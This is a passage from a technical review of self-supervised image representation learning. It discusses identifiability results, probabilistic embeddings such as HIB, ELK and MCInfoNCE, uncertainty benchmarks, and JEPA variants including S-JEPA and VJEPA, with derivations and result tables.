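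| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 (5 of 10 runs) |

The low values in the Gaussian column are close to $2/3$ and $2/4$. A direction has three coordinates and a pair of angles has four (a sine and a cosine for each), but the Gaussian target had only two dimensions, so the encoder seems to have kept two coordinates and lost the others. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place, so two opposite views of an object would have identical features and no score could distinguish them.

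Adding dimensions to the Gaussian target helped, but it still did worse than the matching target. In a related space with 128 dimensions, the matching target had an $R^2$ of 0.967, while a Gaussian target with two extra dimensions had 0.795. Nobody knows the right shape for ordinary photographs, so any choice of target is an assumption about the world.

### What the theorems count as signal

In all these results, the signal is whatever two views share or whatever the context predicts, which may not be what the user cares about. If a photograph shows a cheetah surrounded by snow, nearly every crop contains snow, so training on crops alone treats the snow as signal.

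Von Kügelgen and colleagues' original experiments on Causal3DIdent show this. The table gives the score for predicting each variable from the features.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder retained the background colour perfectly, but predicting the object's class from its features was about as accurate as guessing among the seven classes. Any uncertainty score computed from those features would mostly have reflected uncertainty about the background. Adding colour distortion fixed this, but with larger crops it also lowered the score for the object's own hue from 0.87 to 0.28, which would matter for sorting ripe fruit from unripe. When the researchers changed chosen variables directly in the scene,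 the class remained fully recoverable even if they changed only the positions. Crops are therefore a crude substitute for changing position, perhaps because they can cut off part of the object.

To test one side of the boundary, Mikulasch and Zenke first made two of the five nuisance variables persist over time, which weakens the privacy condition. The encoder had five features, just enough for the five signal variables. When the nuisance had a step-to-step correlation of 0.5, only the kernel density method encoded any of it. At 0.8, all four methods did, with an average $R^2$ of 0.29 to 0.60, and recovery of the signal fell to between 0.60 and 0.88. The signal, at 0.9, was still more predictable, so the best solution should have ignored the nuisance. If the nuisance had been more predictable than the signal, even a perfectly trained encoder with so few features would presumably have encoded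 it at the signal's expense.

They then made one of the five signal variables less predictable by lowering its correlation between steps from 0.9 to 0.5. Its $R^2$ dropped from 0.99 to 0.89 with nearest neighbours and from 0.998 to zero with the log-determinant. At a correlation of 0.05, the nearest-neighbour $R^2$ was 0.04. The other four variables were unaffected. In a driving video, a child's sudden appearance on the road might be similarly hard to predict, so an encoder that discards whatever the earlier frames don't predict could miss the event that most needs a warning.

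### Whether training reaches the optimum

The exact theorems describe the best possible solution, which ordinary training may not reach. Nicollier and colleagues saw this in the torus experiment, even though the target was correct. Five of the ten runs recovered the joint angles almost perfectly, but the other five had an average $R^2$ of only 0.60. The researchers suspect that the failed runs encoded just one of the two angles.

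The failed runs had a higher training loss on average. The squared difference between views averaged 0.093 in those runs and 0.052 in the successful ones. Klindt and colleagues also found that a lower loss went with better recovery. A user who trains several encoders on the same data therefore has some reason to prefer the one with the lowest loss.

It is harder to know how close that encoder is to the optimum. The gap in Mikulasch and Zenke's bound is $\Delta = I[s;c] - \mathcal{F}$, and computing $I[s;c]$ requires the distribution of the real variables. The bound of Klindt and colleagues similarly depends on the true correlation $\rho$. Simulations provide both quantities, but collections of ordinary photographs do not.

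## Encoders that output a distribution for ambiguous inputs

The identifiability theorems assume that each observation $x$ exactly determines the true variables $s$ that produced it. A blurred photograph breaks this assumption, and so does any flat picture of a solid object, since it doesn't show the object's back. Several values of $s$ could have produced such an image, so the most an encoder can recover is the posterior $p(s \mid x)$.

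A probabilistic embedding represents that posterior as a distribution over feature space. In a common form, the encoder outputs a centre and a variance for each feature:

$$q(z \mid x) = N\big(\mu(x), \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2(x))\big).$$

An encoder should give a clear image of a penguin a narrow distribution, and an unclear one a wide distribution somewhere among the representations of aquatic animals. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that this spread expresses uncertainty about an input the model has seen, which is different from uncertainty about a region withheld from it.

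### Learning a spread from pairs

Nobody can label the correct spread, but pairs of related images give indirect evidence of it. A clear 7 always pairs with other 7s. If annotators read a smudged digit as a 1 half the time and as a 7 the other half, it pairs with both 1s and 7s.

**Hedged Instance Embeddings (HIB)**, which Seong Joon Oh and co-workers introduced in 2019, computes the probability that two images match, averaged over samples from their distributions. In a version for features on a sphere, this is

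$$m(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x),\; z' \sim q(z \mid x')}\left[\mathrm{sigmoid}(a\, z^\top z' + b)\right].$$

The loss is $-\log m$ for a related pair and $-\log(1 - m)$ for an unrelated one. Suppose $m$ is 0.99 for features near the right digit and 0.01 for features near the wrong one. If the encoder puts the smudged digit exactly on the 1s, its loss on related pairs is 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, or 2.31 on average. If half of its samples fall near each digit, $m$ is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so spreading out the samples lowers the loss when the image is ambiguous.

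**Expected Likelihood Kernels (ELK)** measure how much two distributions overlap,

$$\int q(z \mid x)\, q(z \mid x')\, dz,$$

and use the negative logarithm as a distance in an ordinary loss. A narrow distribution overlaps strongly with a few others, and a wide one overlaps weakly with many.

**MCInfoNCE** comes from Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*. It computes the contrastive loss InfoNCE on samples instead of exact vectors. If $w(a, b) = \exp(\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, a^\top b)$ measures the similarity of two samples, the loss is

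$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M\, w(z, z^+)}{w(z, z^+) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w(z, z_m^-)}\right].$$

The expectation is over samples $z$, $z^+$ and $z_m^-$ from the distributions of an image, a related image and $M$ unrelated images. The constant $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ sets how close two real variables must be to count as related. Training averages this loss over many such groups of images.

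### Why the spread can be correct

The theorem of Kirchhof and colleagues extends the result of Zimmermann and colleagues for InfoNCE to ambiguous inputs. The real variables again lie evenly on a sphere, but each image now has a posterior of von Mises–Fisher form,

$$p(s \mid x) = C(\kappa(x))\, e^{\kappa(x)\, \mu(x)^\top s},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the most likely value, $\kappa(x)$ is the concentration and $C$ makes the total probability one. A high concentration means a narrow posterior. In ten dimensions, the average cosine between a sample and the centre is about 0.75 when $\kappa = 16$ and 0.97 when $\kappa = 128$.

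The encoder outputs a distribution of the same form with its own $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\hat\kappa(x)$. The theorem assumes that these distributions also cover the sphere evenly when averaged over all images, that $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ is known and that the number of unrelated images grows without limit. The encoder that minimises the loss then satisfies

$$\hat\mu(x) = R\,\mu(x), \qquad \hat\kappa(x) = \kappa(x),$$

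where $R$ is a single rotation or reflection for all images. The proof takes four steps:

1. *Match the chance that two inputs are related.* Define
$$r_p(x, x^+) = \iint p(s \mid x)\, p(s^+ \mid x^+)\, p(s^+ \mid s)\, ds\, ds^+,$$
and let $r_q$ be the same quantity computed from the encoder's distributions. If $S$ is the area of the sphere, the loss approaches $-\mathbb{E}\left[S r_p \log (S r_q)\right]$ over independently drawn pairs of images. This is a cross-entropy, because even coverage of the sphere makes both $S r_p$ and $S r_q$ average to one. It is lowest when $r_q = r_p$ for every pair.

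2. *Reduce this chance to angles and concentrations.* Multiplying von Mises–Fisher densities adds their exponents, so the inner integral has a closed form. Rotating the whole sphere changes nothing, which leaves $r_p = h\big(\mu(x)^\top \mu(x^+), \kappa(x), \kappa(x^+)\big)$. The encoder's $r_q$ is the same function $h$ of its own angles and concentrations.

3. *Recover the concentrations.* Compare an input with itself. The angle is then zero for both the true posterior and the encoder, so only the concentration can differ. Since $h$ increases with the concentration, $\hat\kappa(x) = \kappa(x)$.

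4. *Recover the angles.* With the concentrations fixed, $h$ increases with the dot product, so $\hat\mu(x)^\top \hat\mu(x^+) = \mu(x)^\top \mu(x^+)$ for every pair. As in the proof for exact inputs, the two can then differ only by a rotation or reflection.

As $\kappa(x)$ grows without limit, the posteriors shrink to points and the result becomes the earlier theorem for exact inputs.

### A test with known answers

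To check the theorem, Kirchhof and colleagues used two random networks to define $\mu(x)$ and $\kappa(x)$ in ten dimensions, with concentrations between 16 and 32. They trained the encoders only on related and unrelated inputs, without giving them access to either network. The table gives the rank correlation between true and predicted values, followed by the root mean square error of the concentration.

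| Method | Location, rank correlation | Certainty, rank correlation | Certainty, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIB | 0.82 | −0.02 | about $10^{14}$ |
| ELK | 1.00 | 0.92 | 21.70 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 6.15 |

ELK ranked the inputs best, although the theorem does not cover it. HIB's certainty was unrelated to the truth, but the researchers had removed a regularisation term from the original method because it would have given HIB prior information that the other methods lacked.

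The evidence that MCInfoNCE recovers the exact concentrations, as the theorem guarantees, is weaker. An error of 6.15 is not very small, since always answering 24 would never be wrong by more than 8. For clearer inputs, with concentrations between 64 and 128, the error rose to 125, the rank correlation fell to 0.64, and the predictions were too confident. This is probably because a program replaces the expectation inside the logarithm with an average over a limited number of samples. By Jensen's inequality, this overestimates the loss, especially when the samples vary a lot, which favours distributions that are too narrow.

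The ranking held up fairly well when the researchers broke the theorem's assumptions. The rank correlation for spread was 0.70 with Gaussian posteriors and 0.66 with Laplace posteriors, compared with 0.75 for the correct shape. It stayed above 0.6 for all encoders with 8 to 32 dimensions. However, every method did worse when $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ differed from its true value, which nobody knows for real photographs.

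### Cropped images and human disagreement

CIFAR-10H adds about 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Kirchhof and colleagues trained encoders on some of these images, treating two images as related if they had the same class. They then compared the predicted uncertainty on other images with the entropy of the human labels and with how much of the image remained after random cropping to between 25% and 100% of its width and height.

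| Method | Cropping | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HIB | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ELK | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.68 | 0.29 |

On photographs, the methods ranked in almost the reverse of their order in the simulation. HIB, which had recovered nothing about the true certainty there, matched MCInfoNCE, and ELK came last. So neither success in the simulation nor a proof predicts which method works best on photographs.

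The cropping figures also have an advantage, because the researchers selected the encoders for that measure and not for the other one. For each run, they kept the training epoch whose uncertainty best followed crop size on a separate set of validation images. They chose this criterion because cropping images requires no new labels.

Even so, the gap between 0.68 and 0.29 is large enough to matter. The experiment counted images of the same class as related, so it treated class as meaning. Cropping a picture to a dog's face removes much of the image but leaves no doubt that it shows a dog, so a score for doubt about the class should barely change. The researchers also enlarged each crop to the original size, which blurs it, so a score could track crop size partly by detecting blur. The results suggest that the predicted spread reflects image quality more than doubt about the class. Human labels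 are noisy, though, so even a perfect score would not reach a correlation of 1.

The spread was still useful. When the researchers discarded the images with the lowest certainty, the remaining images more often had a nearest neighbour of the same class. They also used the distributions for image search, returning every image whose centre fell in the region with a 95% probability of containing the query's real variables. For a clear query, this region contained one image of the same class, while for a blurry image of a cat, it also contained images of dogs.

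### Uncertainty on new kinds of image

An encoder is usually used for tasks that its designers did not foresee, so its uncertainty estimates should work on those tasks too. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) built the *URL* benchmark to measure this. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them, without further training, on birds, cars and products from classes that the encoders had never had to distinguish.

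For each test image, the benchmark finds the nearest neighbour in feature space and checks whether the two have the same class. Recall@1 is the share of images that pass this check. The R-AUROC is the AUROC of the uncertainty score at separating the images that fail from those that pass.

MCInfoNCE had the best average R-AUROC, 0.569, just ahead of loss prediction at 0.568. Loss prediction adds a small network that estimates the classifier's own loss on each image. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the test classes reached 0.68 using the entropy of its class probabilities. The researchers therefore call transferable uncertainty an unsolved challenge. MCInfoNCE achieved its result with a ResNet-50 but did poorly with a vision transformer, while loss prediction did well with both. Averages of several classifiers did not transfer well.

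The quality of a model's uncertainty estimates on ImageNet barely predicted their quality on the new images (a rank correlation of 0.09 across models). How often a model assigned higher uncertainty to a cropped ImageNet photograph than to the original was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54.

Kirchhof and colleagues also report that models with a higher R-AUROC agreed more with human uncertainty on five other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across models. Within each model, however, the correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was weak, at roughly 0.1 even for the best. An uncertainty score can also raise the R-AUROC by predicting errors on images that are not ambiguous, such as when an encoder confuses two similar cars in a sharp photograph.

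The next step in Kirchhof's thesis was to scale up. Learning features and learning uncertainty had required conflicting changes to the shared encoder, so each made the other worse. Preventing the uncertainty loss from changing the encoder improved both and allowed the features to be computed once and stored. Training an uncertainty head for a large vision transformer on 92 million samples from ImageNet-21K then took under two and a half hours on one graphics card, instead of 18 days. The resulting uncertainty scores beat the earlier methods on the benchmark.

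This larger system uses loss prediction, so it outputs a single number rather than a distribution. Its scores were higher for ImageNet photographs that people found ambiguous, and they rose as cropping, blur and noise got stronger. The scores had a similar distribution on unfamiliar datasets and on the training data. Kirchhof takes this as evidence that they measure only aleatoric uncertainty, and considers it an advantage, since scores that rose across every new dataset would hide which images are ambiguous. The similar distribution also means that the scores would fail the novelty test.

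Park, Julistiono and colleagues, in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, avoid the special training. They define a representation as reliable if classifiers built on it are accurate for that input across many tasks. To estimate reliability, they check whether an image has the same neighbours in the feature spaces of several encoders. Comparing the features directly does not work, because one space may be a rotated copy of another. With contrastively trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10, neighbour agreement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with −0.05 for the variance of the features. The method needs several encoders, though a later version creates them by adding noise to the weights of one.

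### What a single number leaves out

MCInfoNCE and many related methods give each image a single concentration value. Oji and Fieguth (2026), in *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes*, object that a low concentration also weakens the training signal for a difficult pair. This value may therefore mostly weight each example rather than describe what is uncertain. They criticize VI-SimSiam, an earlier probabilistic method that uses no negative examples, but the thesis had already reported a similar effect in a related loss, where uncertain images had less influence on training.

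Oji and Fieguth's encoder predicts a separate variance for each feature. On CIFAR-10, images closer to another class tended to have a higher average variance (a rank correlation of −0.50 with the margin between classes). The difference was small, with an average variance of 0.663 for the third of images with the smallest margins and 0.635 for the third with the largest.

They also tested novelty detection with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The likelihood score in the table measures how poorly an image's features fit the distribution the model predicts from those features.

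| Score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, separate variances | 0.881 | 0.989 | 0.974 |
| Total variance, separate variances | 0.836 | 0.913 | 0.808 |
| Single concentration, VI-SimSiam | 0.849 | 0.976 | 0.423 |

The single concentration wrongly rated handwritten digits as more certain than familiar photographs. The separate variances avoided this error, and the likelihood did better still. The results also cast some doubt on the idea that a predicted spread is purely aleatoric, because the total variance was usually higher for sharp photographs from new classes, which are not ambiguous. Whether a spread increases for unfamiliar inputs evidently depends on how the model learned it.

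Other recent work uses distributions for different purposes. *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses them in medical imaging to relax the requirement that two strongly altered views have the same features, because enforcing it could erase relevant differences. *Learning Probabilistic Embeddings for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (2026) uses them to divide videos into actions. Wrongly labelled frames generally had higher uncertainty, but some had low uncertainty, and low uncertainty could also be a sign of overfitting.

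### Distributions over image and text embeddings

Captions create ambiguity even when the images are sharp. "A dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, and each photograph fits many captions. Models such as CLIP give each image and each caption a single vector. Because retraining these models takes a lot of compute, most recent methods keep the encoder unchanged and fit distributions to its output.

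*GeoFlowVLM* (2026) learns the joint density of image and text vectors. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the density of captions given an image, which describes how much the image narrows down its caption. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the joint density, which shows how typical the pair is. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian to each class instead of each image and uses it to detect wrong predictions. The method needs as few as ten training images per class.

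In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) combine two uncertainty signals for models that answer questions about images. They call the spread of the image and text embeddings under a Gaussian process aleatoric uncertainty, and the variation among the model's sampled answers epistemic uncertainty. The first label is questionable. If the noise is the same for all inputs, a Gaussian process becomes less certain only as an input moves away from its training points, which indicates unfamiliarity rather than ambiguity.

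Sampling several answers doesn't always reveal ambiguity when the embedding is poor. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that overconfident visual embeddings reduce the variety of sampled answers, so a model can keep giving the same answer about an ambiguous image. Similarly, a distribution fitted to the embeddings afterwards can reveal ambiguity only if the encoder placed ambiguous images apart from clear ones.

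### One peak for two meanings

The von Mises–Fisher distribution has a single peak. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this is usually reasonable, because a degraded image still narrows the possibilities to similar things. But suppose that an image is equally likely to show a penguin or a beaver, and that the two lie 120° apart on an ordinary sphere. The single-peaked distribution with the best fit has the same average vector as the true posterior. This vector points midway between the two animals and has length $\cos 60° = 0.5$, which gives a concentration of about 1.8. The density at the midpoint is then

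$$e^{1.8\,(1 - \cos 60°)} \approx 2.5$$

times the density at either animal, although the image certainly doesn't show whatever lies there.

The low concentration would still be a useful warning, but a user could not use it to distinguish an image that could be a penguin or a beaver from one so dark that it could show almost anything.

Similar meanings cause the opposite problem. If an image is equally likely to show a husky or a wolf, and these lie only 20° apart, the best concentration is about 66. This distribution is so narrow that the image looks almost unambiguous, yet people would disagree about it as much as about the penguin and the beaver, since the entropy over the two meanings is $\log 2$ in both cases. Spread in feature space reflects both how different the possible meanings are and how uncertain the choice between them is. This may explain part of the weak correlation with human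 disagreement on CIFAR-10H, where cats and dogs are separate classes.

A mixture of several peaks can represent both possibilities. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, fits one to the features of two related views, so that the prediction for one view given the other is

$$p(z' \mid z) = \sum_k \pi_k(z)\, N\big(m_k(z), \Sigma_k\big).$$

Here $\pi_k(z)$ is the probability of each possibility. Ordinary training with squared error moves the prediction towards the average of the possibilities, while the mixture recovered the separate possibilities in synthetic tests. It is less certain whether such a posterior is correct in the sense of the MCInfoNCE theorem. The first step of the proof doesn't depend on the shape of the posterior, but the later steps do, and Kirchhof and colleagues left extending the proof to such posteriors to future work.

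An encoder can also output a probability for each category, which can represent two distant meanings at once. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) trained such an encoder on pairs of handwritten digits from the same class. The learned categories matched the digits with 99% accuracy. Digits that the encoder assigned to one category looked typical, while those for which its output had high entropy were outliers without a clear identity. When the researchers added a term to the objective that maximises mutual information, the encoder assigned nearly every digit to a single category with almost no uncertainty.

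## Predicting hidden parts of an input in feature space

A probabilistic embedding represents uncertainty about an input the encoder has received, such as a smudged digit. In a JEPA, the uncertainty is about a part of the input that is hidden during training. Suppose a rectangle covers the middle of a sharp street photograph, and the visible part unambiguously shows pavement, a parked car and open sky. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, which introduced a model called S-JEPA, points out that the covered area could equally well contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal.

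Let $z_c$ be the features of the visible context and $z_t$ those of the hidden target. Doubt about a visible input is the spread of $p(s \mid x)$, while doubt about a hidden part is the spread of $p(z_t \mid z_c)$. Removing the rectangle that covers the target ends the doubt about what is hidden, but doubt about the visible input can remain, because the object underneath might be the penguin, which is a doubtful case even in full view.

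### Two completions

Suppose a context has two equally likely completions, with features −1 and +1. If a predictor answers $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The best answer is therefore 0, which matches neither completion. Huang gives the example of a fork in the road, where the average of going left and going right is hitting the wall. The remaining error of 1 is the variance of the completions, but the predictor outputs only 0, so a user can't distinguish this context from one whose completion always has the feature 0.

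Now suppose the encoder maps both completions to the same point. The predictor can match that point exactly, so the uncertainty disappears. This is fine if the completions are light and dark pavement and the user doesn't care about the shade, but not if they are a pedestrian and empty pavement. The prediction error falls from 1 to 0 in both cases, so a low error doesn't show that the encoder has kept the right distinctions.

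The size of the variance is also a poor guide to how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose an encoder places two equally likely pavement textures at −10 and +10, but places a pedestrian and an empty pavement, also equally likely, at −1 and +1. The variance is then 100 for the texture and only 1 for whether a pedestrian is present.

### How S-JEPA represents several completions

S-JEPA builds on I-JEPA, the original JEPA for images, which gives one exact prediction for each hidden patch. It adds a random vector $r$ of 128 numbers to carry information about the target that the context lacks. Training works as follows:

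1. The program hides four blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and leaves about a quarter of the patches as context. The encoder computes $z_c$ from the context, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes $z_t$ from the target.
2. A small network, the prior $p(r \mid z_c)$, outputs a Gaussian distribution for $r$ from the context alone.
3. A second network, the posterior $q(r \mid z_c, z_t)$, also receives the target's features and outputs a Gaussian for the values of $r$ that would help to predict them.
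4. The program draws $r$ from the posterior, and the predictor $g$ estimates the target features from $z_c$ and $r$.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\|\mathrm{sg}(z_t) - g(z_c, r)\|^2\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r \mid z_c, z_t)\,\|\,p(r \mid z_c)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. On its own, it would let the posterior copy the target into $r$, which would be useless at test time, when the target is unavailable. The second term penalises this copying, because its average is an upper bound on the information that $r$ contains about the target beyond what the context provides. It also trains the prior. For a given context, the best prior is the average of the posteriors for all the targets that could accompany that context.

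At test time, the program discards the posterior and draws $r$ from the prior several times. Each draw gives a different prediction. The uncertainty score for a patch is the variance of these predictions, averaged over the patch's features.

In the two-completion example, the posterior can make $r$ negative for one completion and positive for the other, so the prior has to cover both signs. If the predictor maps negative values to −1 and positive values to +1, each completion appears half the time. The prior has only one peak, so it is the predictor that separates the two completions.

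The weight $\beta$ determines which differences between completions are large enough that representing them lowers the loss. Distinguishing two equally likely completions takes at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, which adds about 0.007 to the loss at S-JEPA's setting of $\beta = 0.01$. If the features are −1 and +1, this lowers the total loss because it removes nearly all of an error of 1. If the features were −0.05 and +0.05, the error would be only 0.0025, so the loss would be lowest if $r$ carried no information. The samples would then show no spread, even though the encoder had given the two completions different features.

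The second term acts on $r$ and does not constrain the encoder. S-JEPA therefore keeps I-JEPA's two safeguards against collapse, the slowly updated copy and the stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$. Without them, its accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 63.9% to 1.2%, about the level of chance. Even with them, the loss does not specifically require the encoder to distinguish a pedestrian from an empty pavement.

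### Whether the spread tracks the error

The researchers compared the spread with the squared error of the average prediction, using 3,000 ImageNet validation images and the smaller of their two models. Across patches from all the images, the rank correlation was 0.33. Within single images, it averaged 0.16 and was positive for 76% of them. The spread is therefore better at indicating which predictions are difficult overall than at locating errors within an image. Even a perfect spread would not give a correlation of 1, because each error depends on the one completion that happened to be in the photograph. Going from 5 draws to 50 brought no consistent improvement, so the weak correlation doesn't seem to be caused by too few samples.

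The paper also presents uncertainty maps in which the spread is concentrated on animals and objects instead of the background. The researchers made these maps by giving the model the whole image as context, so no part was hidden. Under this procedure, the correlation between spread and error within an image averaged only 0.08. The maps are therefore weak evidence about hidden content.

The raw spread was also too narrow. The share of targets below each predicted quantile differed from the stated share by 0.18 on average. Multiplying every standard deviation by one constant, fitted on 500 images, reduced this gap to 0.07 on 500 others. The rescaled spread described the errors better than a constant variance did, so its variation carries some information about them.

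I-JEPA's predictions have no spread, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The paper discusses stronger alternatives, such as a predictor that outputs a variance for each patch, but doesn't report a comparison with them. A comparison with that predictor would be the most informative, because it could show whether the random vector improves the uncertainty score or mainly makes it possible to sample completions.

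### How varied the completions are

To make the samples visible, the researchers trained an image generator to turn predicted features back into pictures. They drew five values of $r$ for each masked image and kept the generator's random noise fixed, so any differences between the pictures came from $r$. The objects and their arrangement varied across the completions. The average perceptual distance between completions, a measure of how different two pictures look, was about four times as high in ambiguous regions as in regions that the context largely determined, such as sky or grass.

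This is the best evidence that S-JEPA's uncertainty is partly semantic. Grass varies a lot at the pixel level, so a model that was uncertain about every surface detail should have produced varied grass. But perceptual distance also depends on colour, shape and position. Two pictures of the same pedestrian in different clothes could be further apart than pictures of a pedestrian and a traffic signal, so the result doesn't show how much of the variation is in the kind of object.

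### What the random vector does to the features

The table compares the features of I-JEPA and S-JEPA for the larger model, a ViT-L/16 trained for 600 epochs. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | I-JEPA | S-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned on 1% of labels | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Scenes (Places205) | 56.5 | 57.1 |
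| Species (iNaturalist 2018) | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| Counting objects | 85.6 | 89.4 |
| Judging distance | 71.2 | 73.8 |

S-JEPA did better on every test except species, where it was four points worse. LeJEPA reached 77.1% on the first test with the same architecture, but the training differed too much for a fair comparison. LeJEPA trained for 100 epochs on several augmented views of each image, while S-JEPA's encoders processed about 2.4 times as many patches in total.

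All the S-JEPA figures in the table come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. The uncertainty results also seem to come from one trained model. The researchers averaged three runs in smaller experiments on 100 ImageNet classes. With the default predictor, S-JEPA reached 63.9% and I-JEPA 61.1%. But I-JEPA worked better with a smaller predictor, and when each method used its best predictor size under the default masking, the scores were 64.1% and 64.0%. The random vector therefore doesn't appear to harm the features much, but there is little evidence that it improves them.

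### VJEPA and the variance of future features

Huang's VJEPA (January 2026) has no separate random vector. Its predictor directly outputs a distribution over the target's features, which in the experiments is a Gaussian with a mean and variance for each feature. The target encoder outputs a Gaussian too. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim q(z_t \mid x_t)}\left[-\log p(z_t \mid z_c)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid x_t)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big).$$

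For one feature with predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the first term is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(z_t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

Huang keeps the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ above zero by sampling the target from the encoder's distribution. If the target were an exact value that the predictor could match, the loss would fall without limit as $\sigma^2$ approached zero.

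This also affects what the variance means. Let $m_t$ and $v_t$ be the mean and variance that the target encoder outputs. By the law of total variance, the best predicted variance is

$$\sigma^2(z_c) = \mathbb{E}[v_t \mid z_c] + \mathrm{Var}(m_t \mid z_c).$$

Only the second part measures how much the possible completions differ. In the two-completion example, with $v_t = 0.04$, the predicted variance is 1.04. If the encoder merges the completions, the variance is 0.04, which is all noise from the target encoder. The weight $\beta$ influences this noise, because the second term of the loss pulls $v_t$ towards 1. Huang acknowledges that the variance estimates become uncalibrated if this regularisation is too weak.

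VJEPA's only experiment is the linear one described earlier, in which a signal competes with a strong distractor. It measured how well the predicted mean recovered the signal but didn't check the predicted variance. It also couldn't have shown that the variance changes with ambiguity, because the system is linear and its Gaussian noise has the same strength at every step. Once such a system has settled, the correct variance is the same for every context.

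The experiment suggests that predicting a variance can make training more stable. At an intermediate distractor strength, the ordinary JEPA's recovery of the signal dropped to an $R^2$ of 0.84, while VJEPA's stayed above 0.90. These figures come from one random seed, although Huang reports that the ordinary JEPA also occasionally collapsed with other seeds. Neither this result nor the proof that VJEPA can discard nuisance variables shows that the variance it predicts reflects meaning.

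### Modelling context and target together

In March 2026, Huang proposed Gaussian Joint Embeddings, which model the joint density $p(z_c, z_t)$. The simplest version fits one Gaussian to the concatenated features. If its mean is zero and its covariance has blocks $C_{cc}$, $C_{ct}$, $C_{tc}$ and $C_{tt}$, the prediction for a new context has

$$\text{mean } C_{tc} C_{cc}^{-1} z_c, \qquad \text{covariance } C_{tt} - C_{tc} C_{cc}^{-1} C_{ct}.$$

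The covariance doesn't depend on the context $z_c$. Suppose half of all contexts have two equally likely completions, −1 and +1, and the other half always have 0. The single Gaussian assigns a variance of 0.5 to every context, which is too low for the ambiguous half and too high for the rest.

Training an encoder with this likelihood has another problem. If the program estimates the covariance $C$ from the same batch of $N$ feature vectors $z_i$, each with $d$ entries, the term that should measure the fit becomes a constant:

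$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i z_i^\top C^{-1} z_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(C^{-1}C) = \frac{d}{2}.$$

Only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C$ remains, and the encoder can lower it without limit by shrinking all the features towards zero. One of Huang's remedies reverses the sign of this term so that the features spread out. The encoder then no longer maximises the likelihood, and the size of the variance depends partly on the reversed term.

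In the mixture version, the predicted variance can depend on the context. The mixture's weights depend on how well the context fits each component, so the prediction draws mainly on the components relevant to that context. Huang tested several versions on 3,000 synthetic pairs in which the target lay on one of three curves, chosen at random, with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. A network that computed the mixture's parameters from the context came closest to the true distribution, giving each curve a weight of about one third and predicting a standard deviation near 0.05. A joint mixture with three fixed components matched the curves only roughly.

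In a second test, the three curves crossed at one point. The network's weights stayed near one third there, so the entropy over its components was about $\log 3$, although all three components gave the same answer. The total variance correctly falls to the noise level where the curves meet. To measure uncertainty about meaning from the weights, a user would first have to merge components that mean the same thing.

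These tests bypassed the encoders and used the raw numbers as features. They show that a mixture can represent several answers, but not that a trained encoder would separate answers by meaning. Huang's image experiments trained encoders but tested other abilities. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 74.5% accuracy with features from one version of the method, compared with 79.0% to 81.5% for three established methods. On handwritten digits, samples from the learned mixture produced sharper and more varied pictures than those from a single Gaussian. This comparison tests the overall density of the features, whereas uncertainty about a hidden part depends on the density given a context.

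### A test for meaning

None of the three papers compares its uncertainty with the range of meanings that the hidden part could have. Rendered scenes would allow this comparison, because researchers could control the hidden object and its surface separately. In one set of scenes, the visible context would leave several kinds of object possible, with known probabilities. In another, it would determine the object but leave its texture random. A score that measures uncertainty about meaning should rise with the number of possible objects and stay about the same when only the texture becomes less predictable. For ordinary photographs, people could guess what is behind the mask, and the entropy of their answers would be the reference.

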